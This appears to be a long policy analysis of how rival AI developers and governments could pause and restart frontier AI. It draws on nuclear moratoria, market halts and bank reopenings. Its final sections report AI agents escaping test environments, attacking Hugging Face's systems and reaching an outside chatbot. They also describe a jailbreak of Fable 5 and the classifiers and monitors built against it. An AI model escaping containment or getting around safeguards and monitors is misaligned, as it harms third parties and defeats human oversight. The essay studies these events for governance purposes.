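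Governments could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by allowing each party fewer chips. For example, the author suggests that permitting a newer model with N chips might give about the same breakout time as permitting a slightly older one with 2N. If someone leaked a more efficient training method or published the weights of a powerful model, the authority in charge would tighten one of the limits to restore the breakout time.

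Nobody has measured that exchange rate between models and chips, and the other figures are one person's estimates. The author thinks AI could improve itself without help within one to two years at the current pace, so a freeze at today's best models would fall short of the target. The author's instinct is to destroy the weights of the newest models, but that can't set the starting point further back than the models anyone can already download, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind. Adding the two estimates gives 18 to 32 months from the best downloadable models to the danger level, with today's chips and research. To guarantee even two years, governments would probably have to limit chips as well.

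The breakout time also shrinks if chips accumulate while models stay frozen. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. That is twice its original lag, because most of its earlier progress came from copying a leader that has now stopped. As its computing power grows, a later attempt succeeds faster:

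| Month when cheating begins | Months needed to catch up | Monitoring needed, in expected detections per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

In Gan's example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if it keeps the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond in time, and 1 if its rival catches it in time and both resume racing. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32%. Inspectors with less time have to monitor more intensively to reach that figure. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement compared with a race, so neither will pay for more than 0.056 expected detections per month. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

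The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never sign if it cost twice as much. Requiring both to do the same safety research would make cooperation more valuable and extend the agreement to 25.5 months. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up 4.4 months from the start, and the agreement would fail at the original monitoring cost.

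Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the 19 months is not a forecast. The trend is more reliable. Under a freeze on models that doesn't cover chips, each side has less and less time to respond, even though neither has visibly advanced. Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes it. If a temporary lead does little harm, the shrinking response time matters much less. In the same scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day of a 36-month pause would pass the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts.

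### What inspectors can learn from an idle data centre

It is easier to check that a data centre is off than that it is doing only permitted work. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each drawing a kilowatt including its cooling. At full use the site draws 100 megawatts, so if it is supposed to be off, even a few megawatts would be noticeable. If it is allowed to serve customers with an older model, it could legitimately draw nearly 100 megawatts, and a 1% measurement error could hide 1,000 chips. Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were computing.

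Power readings are a poor guide to whether chips are training a model or only running one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a government could disguise training as ordinary use by accepting some loss of efficiency. They see more promise in restricting the connections between groups of chips, because training a large model normally requires fast links among thousands of chips, while answering users' questions does not. Inspectors could also examine the code briefly, record the power and network patterns of permitted work, and investigate any later departure from them.

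Barnett and colleagues rated how ready such methods were in 2025. They saw no technological hurdle to inspecting data centres, monitoring them continuously or verifying that a chip factory had shut down. Chips that report their location or enforce limits on their use received the lowest rating, which meant that no working prototype existed. Governments that wanted a complete shutdown could therefore begin with inspectors and cameras. A suspension that allowed some uses and banned others would be harder to verify. Most of the plans that Barnett and colleagues reviewed relied on at least some of the least developed methods.

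Inspectors also have to find every site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, and checks of building designs for hidden rooms, but a well-guarded or underwater site would be hard to find with these methods. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips from the factory onwards, partly because many small data centres can work together on one training run. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

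Even if A knew that all of B's servers were off, it would not know how soon B could restart. B might have a repaired model in storage and staff waiting to launch it. The power test also becomes much less useful once the first permitted service restarts, so inspectors would need another method ready before then.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–1961

When the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, it showed how much a party can prepare during a suspension. The suspension had begun with separate promises. In March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop if the other nuclear powers did. The United States and Britain went ahead with tests they had planned. That summer, Western and Soviet experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could detect most explosions. President Eisenhower then offered to stop for a year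 from 31 October, when talks on a treaty would open in Geneva, and Britain made a similar offer.

All three governments hurried to test before the talks. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September and exploded two more bombs in early November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to it, and the Soviet tests stopped.

The three governments had no signed agreement and no inspectors. Scientists soon calculated that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, which weakened the case for the monitoring network. The United States extended its promise to the end of 1959. On 29 December, Eisenhower announced that the promise would then expire and that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. The Soviet Union said it would not test unless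 the Western powers did. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

Work on weapons continued. American scientists at Los Alamos ran small experiments that released almost no nuclear energy. In July 1961, as the crisis over Berlin grew, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that testing would resume that autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, but Khrushchev overruled him. The Soviet Union announced the decision at the end of August and exploded the first bomb on 1 September. More than 50 tests followed in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever, of about 50 megatons.

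The United States answered with a small underground test in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the Soviet restart. Its atmospheric series, which included much larger weapons, did not begin until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the restart. A government or company can therefore take much longer to resume the work it needs to do than to show that it has restarted. If B answered A's restart by opening its assistant to a few thousand users, it would have responded publicly, but A would keep most of its advantage.

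In March 1962, President Kennedy explained why the United States had not stayed ready to resume nuclear testing while it was suspended. He said leading scientists would not keep preparing for an experiment that might never take place, and large laboratories could not remain on alert until another country broke an agreement. He called this "impossible of execution". AI companies might have the same trouble keeping their best engineers through a long suspension.

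The United States kept a far larger arsenal throughout, so the Soviet head start did not decide the arms race, but it did change what American officials would accept. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, supported it on condition that the government continue underground tests, maintain its laboratories, improve its detection of foreign tests, and stay ready to resume atmospheric testing promptly. The government kept facilities at Johnston Atoll in the Pacific ready to resume these tests until Congress stopped the funding in 1993.

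Neither side resumed atmospheric testing, so a suspension can last while the parties openly prepare to end it. The preparations may not be why it lasted, because both sides could do most of the testing they wanted underground.

### The American order of October 2025

The United States stopped underground nuclear explosions as well in 1992, and has since maintained its weapons with computer simulations and experiments that don't produce a nuclear chain reaction. The moratorium permits this research, which has reduced the need to resume explosive testing. On 29 October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests to begin immediately "on an equal basis" with other countries. Four days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions for now, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing* (2025).

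The United States could not have resumed nuclear testing immediately. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, estimated in *ACA Responds to Trump's Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) that even contained underground tests would take at least 36 months to prepare. Officials in Trump's first term had ordered the preparation time cut from years to as little as six months. The New York Times' *Trump's call to resume nuclear testing* reported that experts thought this unrealistic because equipment at the Nevada site had fallen into disrepair or disappeared. Much of the country's readiness to test had lapsed over three decades, even though the laboratories stayed open.

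Rivals reacted to the announcement before any test took place. The Kremlin said Russia would test if the United States did, Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) expected other countries to follow too, and to use their tests to catch up with American knowledge. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China fewer than 50, so China would probably learn more from each new one. So a party that is ahead when a suspension begins can end up worse off by ending it, even if it is the first to resume.

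The US government has since worked on detecting other countries' tests. On 30 September 2026, its National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) linked the experiment to allegations that China was secretly testing with the muffling technique that had troubled negotiators in 1959. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the two governments were considering visits to each other's nuclear sites.

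In November, the United States launched an unarmed Minuteman III missile shortly before Trump was due to meet the leaders of Russia and China, when they were expected to discuss limits on nuclear weapons. The Air Force said it had scheduled the launch years earlier and was not responding to world events (Cook 2026, *US tests nuclear-capable missile before Trump, Xi, Putin summit*). Rivals are more likely to believe such an explanation if they knew the schedule beforehand. AI companies could likewise announce their standby drills in advance, so that a rival doesn't mistake one for a restart.

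## Rules for the order and speed of return

A company that announces its standby drills may calm its rival, but the company can still restart first. The agreement can reduce the gain from restarting first by shortening the time a company runs alone. Suppose the original payoffs in the restart game, with F at 8 and L at 0, describe a ten-day head start, and that both move linearly towards M as the head start shrinks. The highest chance of a rival's restart at which waiting still pays, p*, is then 1 − d/15 for a head start of d days. It is one-third for ten days, two-thirds for five days and about 93% for one day. In the prisoner's dilemma, where F was 12, any head start shorter than seven and a half days turns the game back into a stag hunt.

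### Advance notice and the right to match

Under a notice rule, A must tell B a set number of days before restarting, so that B can book servers and recall staff. If B needs ten days to reopen and A must give seven days' notice, A runs alone for only three days and p* rises to 80%. Governments might already have a channel for these notices. Amodei welcomed White House steps in September to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which could also carry restart notices.

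A notice rule needs monitoring and penalties, because a company that means to cheat won't give notice. Notice also tells rivals when a company plans to return, which gives them a reason to return first unless the agreement bars it. And a company could file a notice every week so that it was always free to return, until its rivals stopped paying attention. The parties could discourage this by making any company that withdraws a notice wait a month before filing another.

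A matching right lets every other party restart as soon as one does. If B could respond immediately, F and L would both equal M, and p* would rise to 100%. A would then gain nothing by going first, even in the prisoner's dilemma.

A matching right would let B restart an assistant that may still be faulty just because A's had passed its review. The right should therefore apply only when a party breaks the agreement, and even then it may not deter a breach. If B expects to lose more by running a faulty assistant than it would win back in customers, B will keep its assistant off, and A can restart knowing that. A false report of a breach could trigger an unwanted restart, so someone neutral should confirm the breach first. B also can't match a restart it can't see, such as A's use of a model in its own research.

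If a regulator can order A to switch off again within a day, such an order is a better remedy than matching, because it shortens A's head start just as much and leaves no faulty system running.

### One date for everyone

If A and B must return together, neither can lawfully gain a lead. Suppose A's repair is ready on day 21 and B's on day 31. If both return on day 31, A's customers wait ten extra days for an assistant that has already been repaired, which costs about $140 million at the earlier figure of $100 million a week. If both return on day 21, B runs a faulty assistant for ten days. If that adds two percentage points to the chance of a $20 billion disaster, the expected harm is $400 million. The later date is therefore better unless B's fault adds less than about 0.7 percentage points.

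Letting A return alone on day 21 avoids both problems, but it harms B and worsens everyone's incentives before day 21. A could compensate B by handing over what it earns from B's customers, but A would have less reason to repair its assistant quickly, and a court might see the arrangement as two competitors dividing a market.

The wait for a common restart date grows with the number of parties. If each repair takes 20 days on average, and an unfinished repair is equally likely to finish on any given day, the slower of two repairs takes 30 days on average and the slowest of five takes about 46. A developer that never fixed its system would keep the other systems suspended permanently.

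A limited window would reduce these problems. Once A passes, B might have 14 days to pass as well. If B passed in that time, both would return immediately; otherwise, A would return alone when the 14 days ended. A could gain nothing from passing up to two weeks sooner than B, and no rival could delay A by more than two weeks.

### Returning after passing a review

The parties could instead let each company return as soon as it passes. Influenza researchers did something similar when they lifted their pause country by country. Under this rule, safe systems don't have to wait for unsafe ones, and every company has a strong reason to finish its repair.

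But the rule lets A lawfully gain ten days alone by being faster, and the pressure shifts to the reviewer. If each review takes a week and the reviewer reads A's file first, A gains a week for reasons unrelated to safety. Each company will also press the reviewer to decide quickly on its own system and to examine its rival's thoroughly.

The reviewer could examine all the systems in parallel and announce its verdicts every 14 days. This would prevent daily lobbying, but it wouldn't reduce the average reward for speed. A company that is one day ahead has a one in 14 chance that an announcement falls between its own pass and its rival's. If that happens, it gets a 14-day lead, so its average lead is still one day. The pressure would also peak just before each announcement. The 14-day window is a better remedy because it starts when the first company passes, and nobody can aim for it.

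Sharing safety findings shortens the lead directly. If A tells B what caused the fault, and this cuts B's remaining work from ten days to four, p* rises from one-third to 73%. B's repair will probably be better too. A may not want to give away the advantage it earned, so the reviewer could withhold its verdict until A discloses the cause, the attacks it tried and the tests it used. A could keep the details of its repair private. This would also reduce the risk that B copies a hidden flaw and both systems pass but later fail in the same way. The reviewer would have to keep the attacks secret from anyone who might use them while B's assistant is still vulnerable.

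### Staged return with caps

A staged return lets the safe company start before its rival but limits how many of the rival's customers it can take. In the earlier example, four million of B's customers moved to A during the ten days when only A was running, and the quarter who stayed brought A $240 million over the next year. If A could serve only one million people at first, all of them B's customers, and a quarter again stayed, they would bring in $60 million. If A could readmit only its own former customers, it would take almost none of B's.

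If the cap limited the number of customers, A would fill the places with the most valuable ones it could find, and a single business account might serve a million people. The cap should therefore count people or volume of use. Limiting what the system is allowed to do can match the danger more closely. After the hospital attack, for example, A's assistant might be allowed to draft letters several weeks before it could write code.

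Unlike a common date or a full return on passing, staged return also gives the reviewer evidence from real use before the system is fully back. Anthropic brought Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 back in stages, but not after a joint suspension, so that case can't show whether caps would satisfy a rival.

Limits on the number of users would barely constrain a model that speeds up research, because a company may need only a few hundred of its own engineers to use it. The parties would have to cap the computing power the company could use for research.

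### How US stock markets reopen a share

US stock markets have a rule for who restarts first. A share trades on about a dozen exchanges, and the one that lists it is its primary exchange. Under a plan that began operating in 2013, the price of a large company's share can normally move only 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, the primary exchange halts trading everywhere for at least five minutes. It then runs a reopening auction, which collects buy and sell orders and sets a price at which they can be filled.

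At first, the other exchanges had to wait only ten minutes for the primary exchange to reopen. After that, they could generally start without it.

On 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply as the markets opened, and there were 1,278 trading halts, compared with 39 on a typical day. Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) counted 79 securities that halted at least five times in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the New York Stock Exchange. According to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the markets, found that reopening auctions on one exchange had left many orders unfilled. Those orders could push the price to its limit again soon after trading resumed. One trader told Wilson and colleagues that the market needed "not a time-based halt but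 a liquidity-based halt", meaning one that lasts until there are enough buyers and sellers to settle on a price.

The SEC removed the ten-minute right in January 2017. Under its order, the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017), the other exchanges must wait until the primary exchange reopens, unless a technical fault prevents it from reopening. The primary exchanges also agreed to extend an auction that doesn't balance and to accept a wider range of prices with each extension. The changes took effect that November. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), the exchanges later reported stable prices after halts, including during the turbulence of February 2018, but had not faced another day like 24 August 2015.

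Rival exchanges had commercial reasons to object. Wilson and colleagues also wanted them to send their orders to the primary exchange during a halt, and acknowledged that exchanges with many listings might seem to benefit most. They expected the financial effect to be small because halts are rare, though their own exchange had many listings.

A and B could borrow the main features of this rule. The exchanges know before any halt which one will reopen first, so they can't gain by racing, and the halt ends when a condition is met. If A and B named an auditor to fill the role of the primary exchange, they could also name a substitute in case the auditor couldn't work.

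The analogy fails because a share is the same on every exchange, so one auction can set a price for all of them, whereas A's assistant passing its review is weak evidence about whether B's is safe. The other exchanges also lose only minutes of trading, while B could lose weeks. Exchanges can widen the range of acceptable prices to restart trading at little risk, but a reviewer who relaxed the safety threshold every week would eventually let a dangerous system return.

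### The bank reopening of March 1933

In March 1933, the US government closed every bank in the country and then let them reopen in stages. Michigan had closed its banks on 14 February to prevent a panic, but the closure convinced people elsewhere that their banks were unsafe too. Between 8 February and 8 March, the cash held by the public rose by $1.78 billion, or more than 30%. President Roosevelt's nationwide closure began on 6 March. Three days later, Congress passed a law that let the Treasury license sound banks to reopen and let the Federal Reserve, the central bank, issue extra currency to support them.

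Roosevelt explained the order in which banks would reopen in a radio address on Sunday 12 March. Licensed banks in the 12 cities with a Federal Reserve Bank would open on Monday, those in about 250 other cities with clearing houses on Tuesday, and the rest from Wednesday. Depositors queued to put their money back. Silber (2009) calculated in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that by the end of the month they had returned $1.18 billion, two-thirds of the earlier increase in cash held outside banks. On 12 April, 4,215 banks were still closed.

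Silber doubts that the inspections alone persuaded people who understood banking, since nobody could examine thousands of banks in a week. He gives most of the credit to an implicit guarantee. The Federal Reserve would lend reopened banks whatever cash they needed, and Roosevelt had promised to ask Congress to cover the Federal Reserve's losses. Other economists have disputed how much the closure itself achieved. One, Barrie Wigmore, complained that officials had no standards for judging which banks should reopen.

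Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023), in *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, found plenty of evidence that officials reopened banks hastily. Federal examiners began sorting the national banks only on 8 March, using old inspection reports. Officials also wanted every community to have a bank, which gave them a reason to license weak ones. Jesse Jones, who headed the government's bank rescue agency, later wrote that "a great many unsound banks" had been allowed to resume business.

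Roosevelt had told listeners that a bank opening later was "in exactly the same status" as one opening on Monday, but depositors treated an early date as a sign of strength. By July, relative to their position before the closure, banks that had fully reopened in March had 15% more assets than those that reopened between April and June, according to NBER's *Lessons from the Federal Bank Holiday of 1933* (2023). Part of that gap arose because larger and better-capitalised banks tended to reopen first. But weak banks that officials reopened early also attracted deposits, and far more than strong banks that reopened late. The effect lasted until at least 1940.

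This is better evidence of a lasting first-mover advantage than the surveys of AI customers, because it comes from rivals that had all stopped together. It also shows how much a hurried review can harm a sound company that comes second. Yet Jaremski and colleagues found no measurable effect on how quickly local economies recovered. If AI services behaved the same way, the order of return could matter a great deal to A and B but much less to their customers.

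Some states also reopened banks in stages. Massachusetts at first limited withdrawals to $10, for food, fuel and medicine. This met the most urgent needs while limiting the risk of another run.

The banks were dangerous for a different reason than AI systems are. Fear alone could ruin a sound bank, so a guarantee that calmed depositors also made the bank safer. Public confidence wouldn't fix A's assistant, and a promise to cover A's losses might make A less careful. The government could also repay depositors if it licensed a bad bank by mistake, but it couldn't reverse the deaths from an attack on a hospital.

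### Pausing first and resuming if talks fail

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research and development before reaching any agreement with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues for pausing as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. American officials would then try hard to negotiate a deal, such as the project's Plan A or the stricter treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Plan A would have several companies in several countries scale up slowly under verification, over perhaps a decade instead of a year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

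If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, the United States would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China" and try to slow China down. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. In the project's model, the delays from smaller measures are far too short. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

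This condition for resuming leaves a lot to judgement. Someone in the American government would have to decide that the talks had failed, and an official who wanted to restart could decide that early. China could prolong the talks while continuing its own research, since each month of talks might shrink the United States' lead by up to a month.

The speed limit is also hard to apply without knowing how far China has progressed. If American officials put their lead at six months but could be wrong by three, they can safely give up only three months in total. If China hid its progress, American officials might feel forced to resume at nearly full speed. Chinese officials could reason the same way about the United States, so each government's suspicion would lead the other to resume faster.

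Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable in November. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would now support a pause in frontier development, but only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China, and that he warned against the United States delaying alone. Amodei wants the agreement before the pause, whereas Lifland hopes the pause will help produce the agreement.

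There is little evidence about how China would respond. Beijing dismissed Amodei's September proposal as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But that proposal also asked Washington to deny China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, so the reaction doesn't show what China would do if American companies stopped. An older post, *We're not ready*, argues that even a moratorium without international enforcement would send a strong signal abroad, though its author had very low confidence in that view. The Soviet Union's 1958 promise to stop nuclear testing modestly supports that view, since American and British offers followed within months.

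Others reject the reason for pausing. Semafor reported that supporters of faster development dismissed the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. Lifland's argument depends on that outcome being likely enough to justify the delay, not on its being inevitable.

A harder objection is that a country can use its lead only once. If the United States used three months of a six-month lead on talks that failed, only three would remain for safety work later, when its models would be more capable and the extra time might be more useful. Lifland's answer depends on how long that safety work will take. If the work takes a year or less, the United States may do better to save its lead for the most dangerous stage. If it takes many years, six months won't be enough whenever the United States uses them, and even a modest improvement in the chance of a deal could justify pausing now.

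## AI systems that were suspended and came back

No group of frontier developers has tried these rules for restarting. The nearest evidence comes from six suspensions between 2023 and 2026. In five, one company stopped while its rivals carried on. Those five cases show who judged the repair and what evidence they accepted, but little about whether rivals would have waited for each other. In the sixth, several Chinese companies switched off much the same function during the same hours.

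### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Project Glasswing, a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

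The order did not restrict American users, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone and kept its other models running. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they need a way to verify their users' identities. A developer that could already check nationality could have kept serving its American customers, so the same order could affect two rivals very differently.

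The government did not at first explain what Anthropic had to repair. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

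Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code. The company argued in June that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial model, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new frontier releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a clear and fair process set out in law.

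The comparison with other models is a good argument about this one finding. If an attacker can get the same help from a model still on sale, removing Fable 5 protects nobody from that attack. The comparison is weaker evidence about the safeguards as a whole, because a technique that produced harmless work for Amazon's researchers might produce something worse for someone else. Anthropic also ran the tests itself, and it had a financial interest in the result because it was losing business while the model was suspended.

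Anthropic built a repair anyway. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests and answers. The company worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. Anthropic replies that the few answers that get through may contain information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Even so, the 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, not to others that attackers might find.

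The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic sets its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably innocent, so that someone who gets slightly past them still gets nothing harmful. It calls these extra refusals a safety margin, and had already given Fable 5 a much larger one than any earlier model. Anthropic believes Amazon's researchers bypassed the classifiers only for requests within that margin.

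A wide margin makes it harder to agree on a danger threshold. An outsider would have thought that someone had defeated a safeguard, but Anthropic thought the safeguard had worked because it still blocked the harmful requests. A and B would need to agree beforehand whether a breach of the margin counts as a failure. If it does, a developer with a wide margin will fail more often than one that never blocked the requests in that margin.

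### Who cleared the two models, and by what standard

The Commerce Department announced the decision on 30 June, when its secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5 "to ensure alignment across the US Government", as GovCon Wire reported. That wording suggests that other agencies had a say, but Lutnick did not name them. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards. Anthropic also names the Treasury, several national security agencies and the White House offices for cyber policy and for science, but only as bodies it had worked with on the policy behind an executive order of 2 June. These statements don't show whether the return needed every agency's consent or only the Commerce Department's. If it needed every agency's, any one of them could have kept Fable 5 suspended.

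The government published no standard that Fable 5 had to meet. Anthropic wrote that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act". The technology analysts at Constellation Research wrote in *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the biggest lesson was the lack of a set process for US approval of frontier models.

The test results don't show what the standard for ending the suspension was either. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were already that strong, the new classifier is unlikely to be the only reason the suspension ended. Anthropic's promises may also have helped. When Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for some users on 26 June, his letter cited significant progress in the talks and the company's commitment to help develop standards for assessing models. Four days later,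 Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

These promises may well make later models safer, but they are not evidence that Fable 5 was safe on 30 June. They also make the case a poor precedent for a rival, which could not tell from it what to fix or offer.

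The models returned in stages. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 reopened to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. Access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for foreign partners.

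The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first. That order makes sense if the risk depends on who uses a system as well as what it can do, since a known group of defenders is unlikely to misuse it and may be more vulnerable without it. But the two approvals were only four days apart, so the first stage can't have produced much evidence for the second. Subscribers' use of Fable 5 was limited in its first week, but this looks like a pricing decision because they could buy more afterwards.

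Rivals kept selling their models during the suspension, including some that had matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. The number of customers they gained is not publicly known. Few customers probably left Anthropic for good, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so hardly anyone had built their work around it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Suspending an established product could turn out quite differently.

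Amazon competes with Anthropic in selling AI models, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so it stood to lose from the suspension. Nothing suggests it acted in bad faith. But a competitor without a stake in Anthropic could gain a great deal by sending officials an equally minor finding.

A shared measure of severity would make that harder. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and proposes to score each jailbreak on four points:

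- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first point. The draft is mainly a guide to how urgently a developer should respond, so it could become a shared danger threshold. It does not say how complete a repair must be before a suspended model may return, the question that took up most of those 19 days.

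### OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately paused its frontier models in research wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also halted reinforcement learning (the stage of training where a model learns by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

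No outsider set a condition for restarting. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the requirements the company chose for itself. The company separated risky work more strictly from the internet and its own networks, so that getting out would take more than one breach, and began testing those barriers continuously with simulated attacks. It also widened its monitoring of what models do during training and testing.

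When the monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so the default when in doubt is to stop. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and a less careful rival could use that computing power for research.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it must do about them, while it worked to meet those rules. OpenAI therefore wrote the standard, gathered the evidence and judged whether it had met the standard, all within a few weeks. The new requirements were stricter than the old ones, so the revision was not a way to make restarting easier.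 But nobody could have predicted from a published test when the pause would end.

OpenAI first restored a limited and more secure way of running code, then decided separately whether each research task could resume. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Much of the work on Astra, an upcoming model that OpenAI thought might have reached its "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, was still suspended in mid-August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned training runs remained on hold while smaller ones continued.

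A joint agreement could copy this order, because the small runs and the safety research produce evidence before anyone takes the most dangerous step. However, someone would have to decide what counts as safety research. OpenAI could decide that alone, but under a joint agreement B would want to know whether A's "alignment work" was also teaching A how to build a stronger model.

On 10 August, while parts of the work on Astra were paused, OpenAI said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). That may have been a reasonable forecast, but OpenAI had made the decision early, and an outside judge would have wanted to know what test result could have changed it.

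Rivals did not join the pause. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic also reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three in which its models had got out of test environments and reached real systems, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report on the Beijing news site Qianlong. By late September, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, frozen the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training. OpenAI and Anthropic thus slowed parts of their work within a few months of each other, but neither made its slowdown conditional on the other's.

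### The second pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent under test reached an outside chatbot, although the company had meant to keep the agent off the internet. OpenAI disclosed the incident five days later and said it had again paused training of its most capable models. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running.

Accounts differ on how much else stopped. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, quotes Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who wrote that all use of the most capable models had stopped until the company had hardened its systems further. Qianlong, relaying China's state broadcaster, reports that the pause covered training, evaluation and any use of the models with tools. A rival that had agreed to match the pause would need to know which account was right.

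This time OpenAI announced that training would stay off until it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and had done more red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. This condition is clearer than anything the company had published in August, but the red-teaming requirement is weak because a company can meet it just by doing the tests, whatever they find.

Three days after the announcement, OpenAI published a stricter proposal. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treated a full safety case as a goal and was still writing a framework for safety cases. Training resumed on 1 October, three days after the paper was published.

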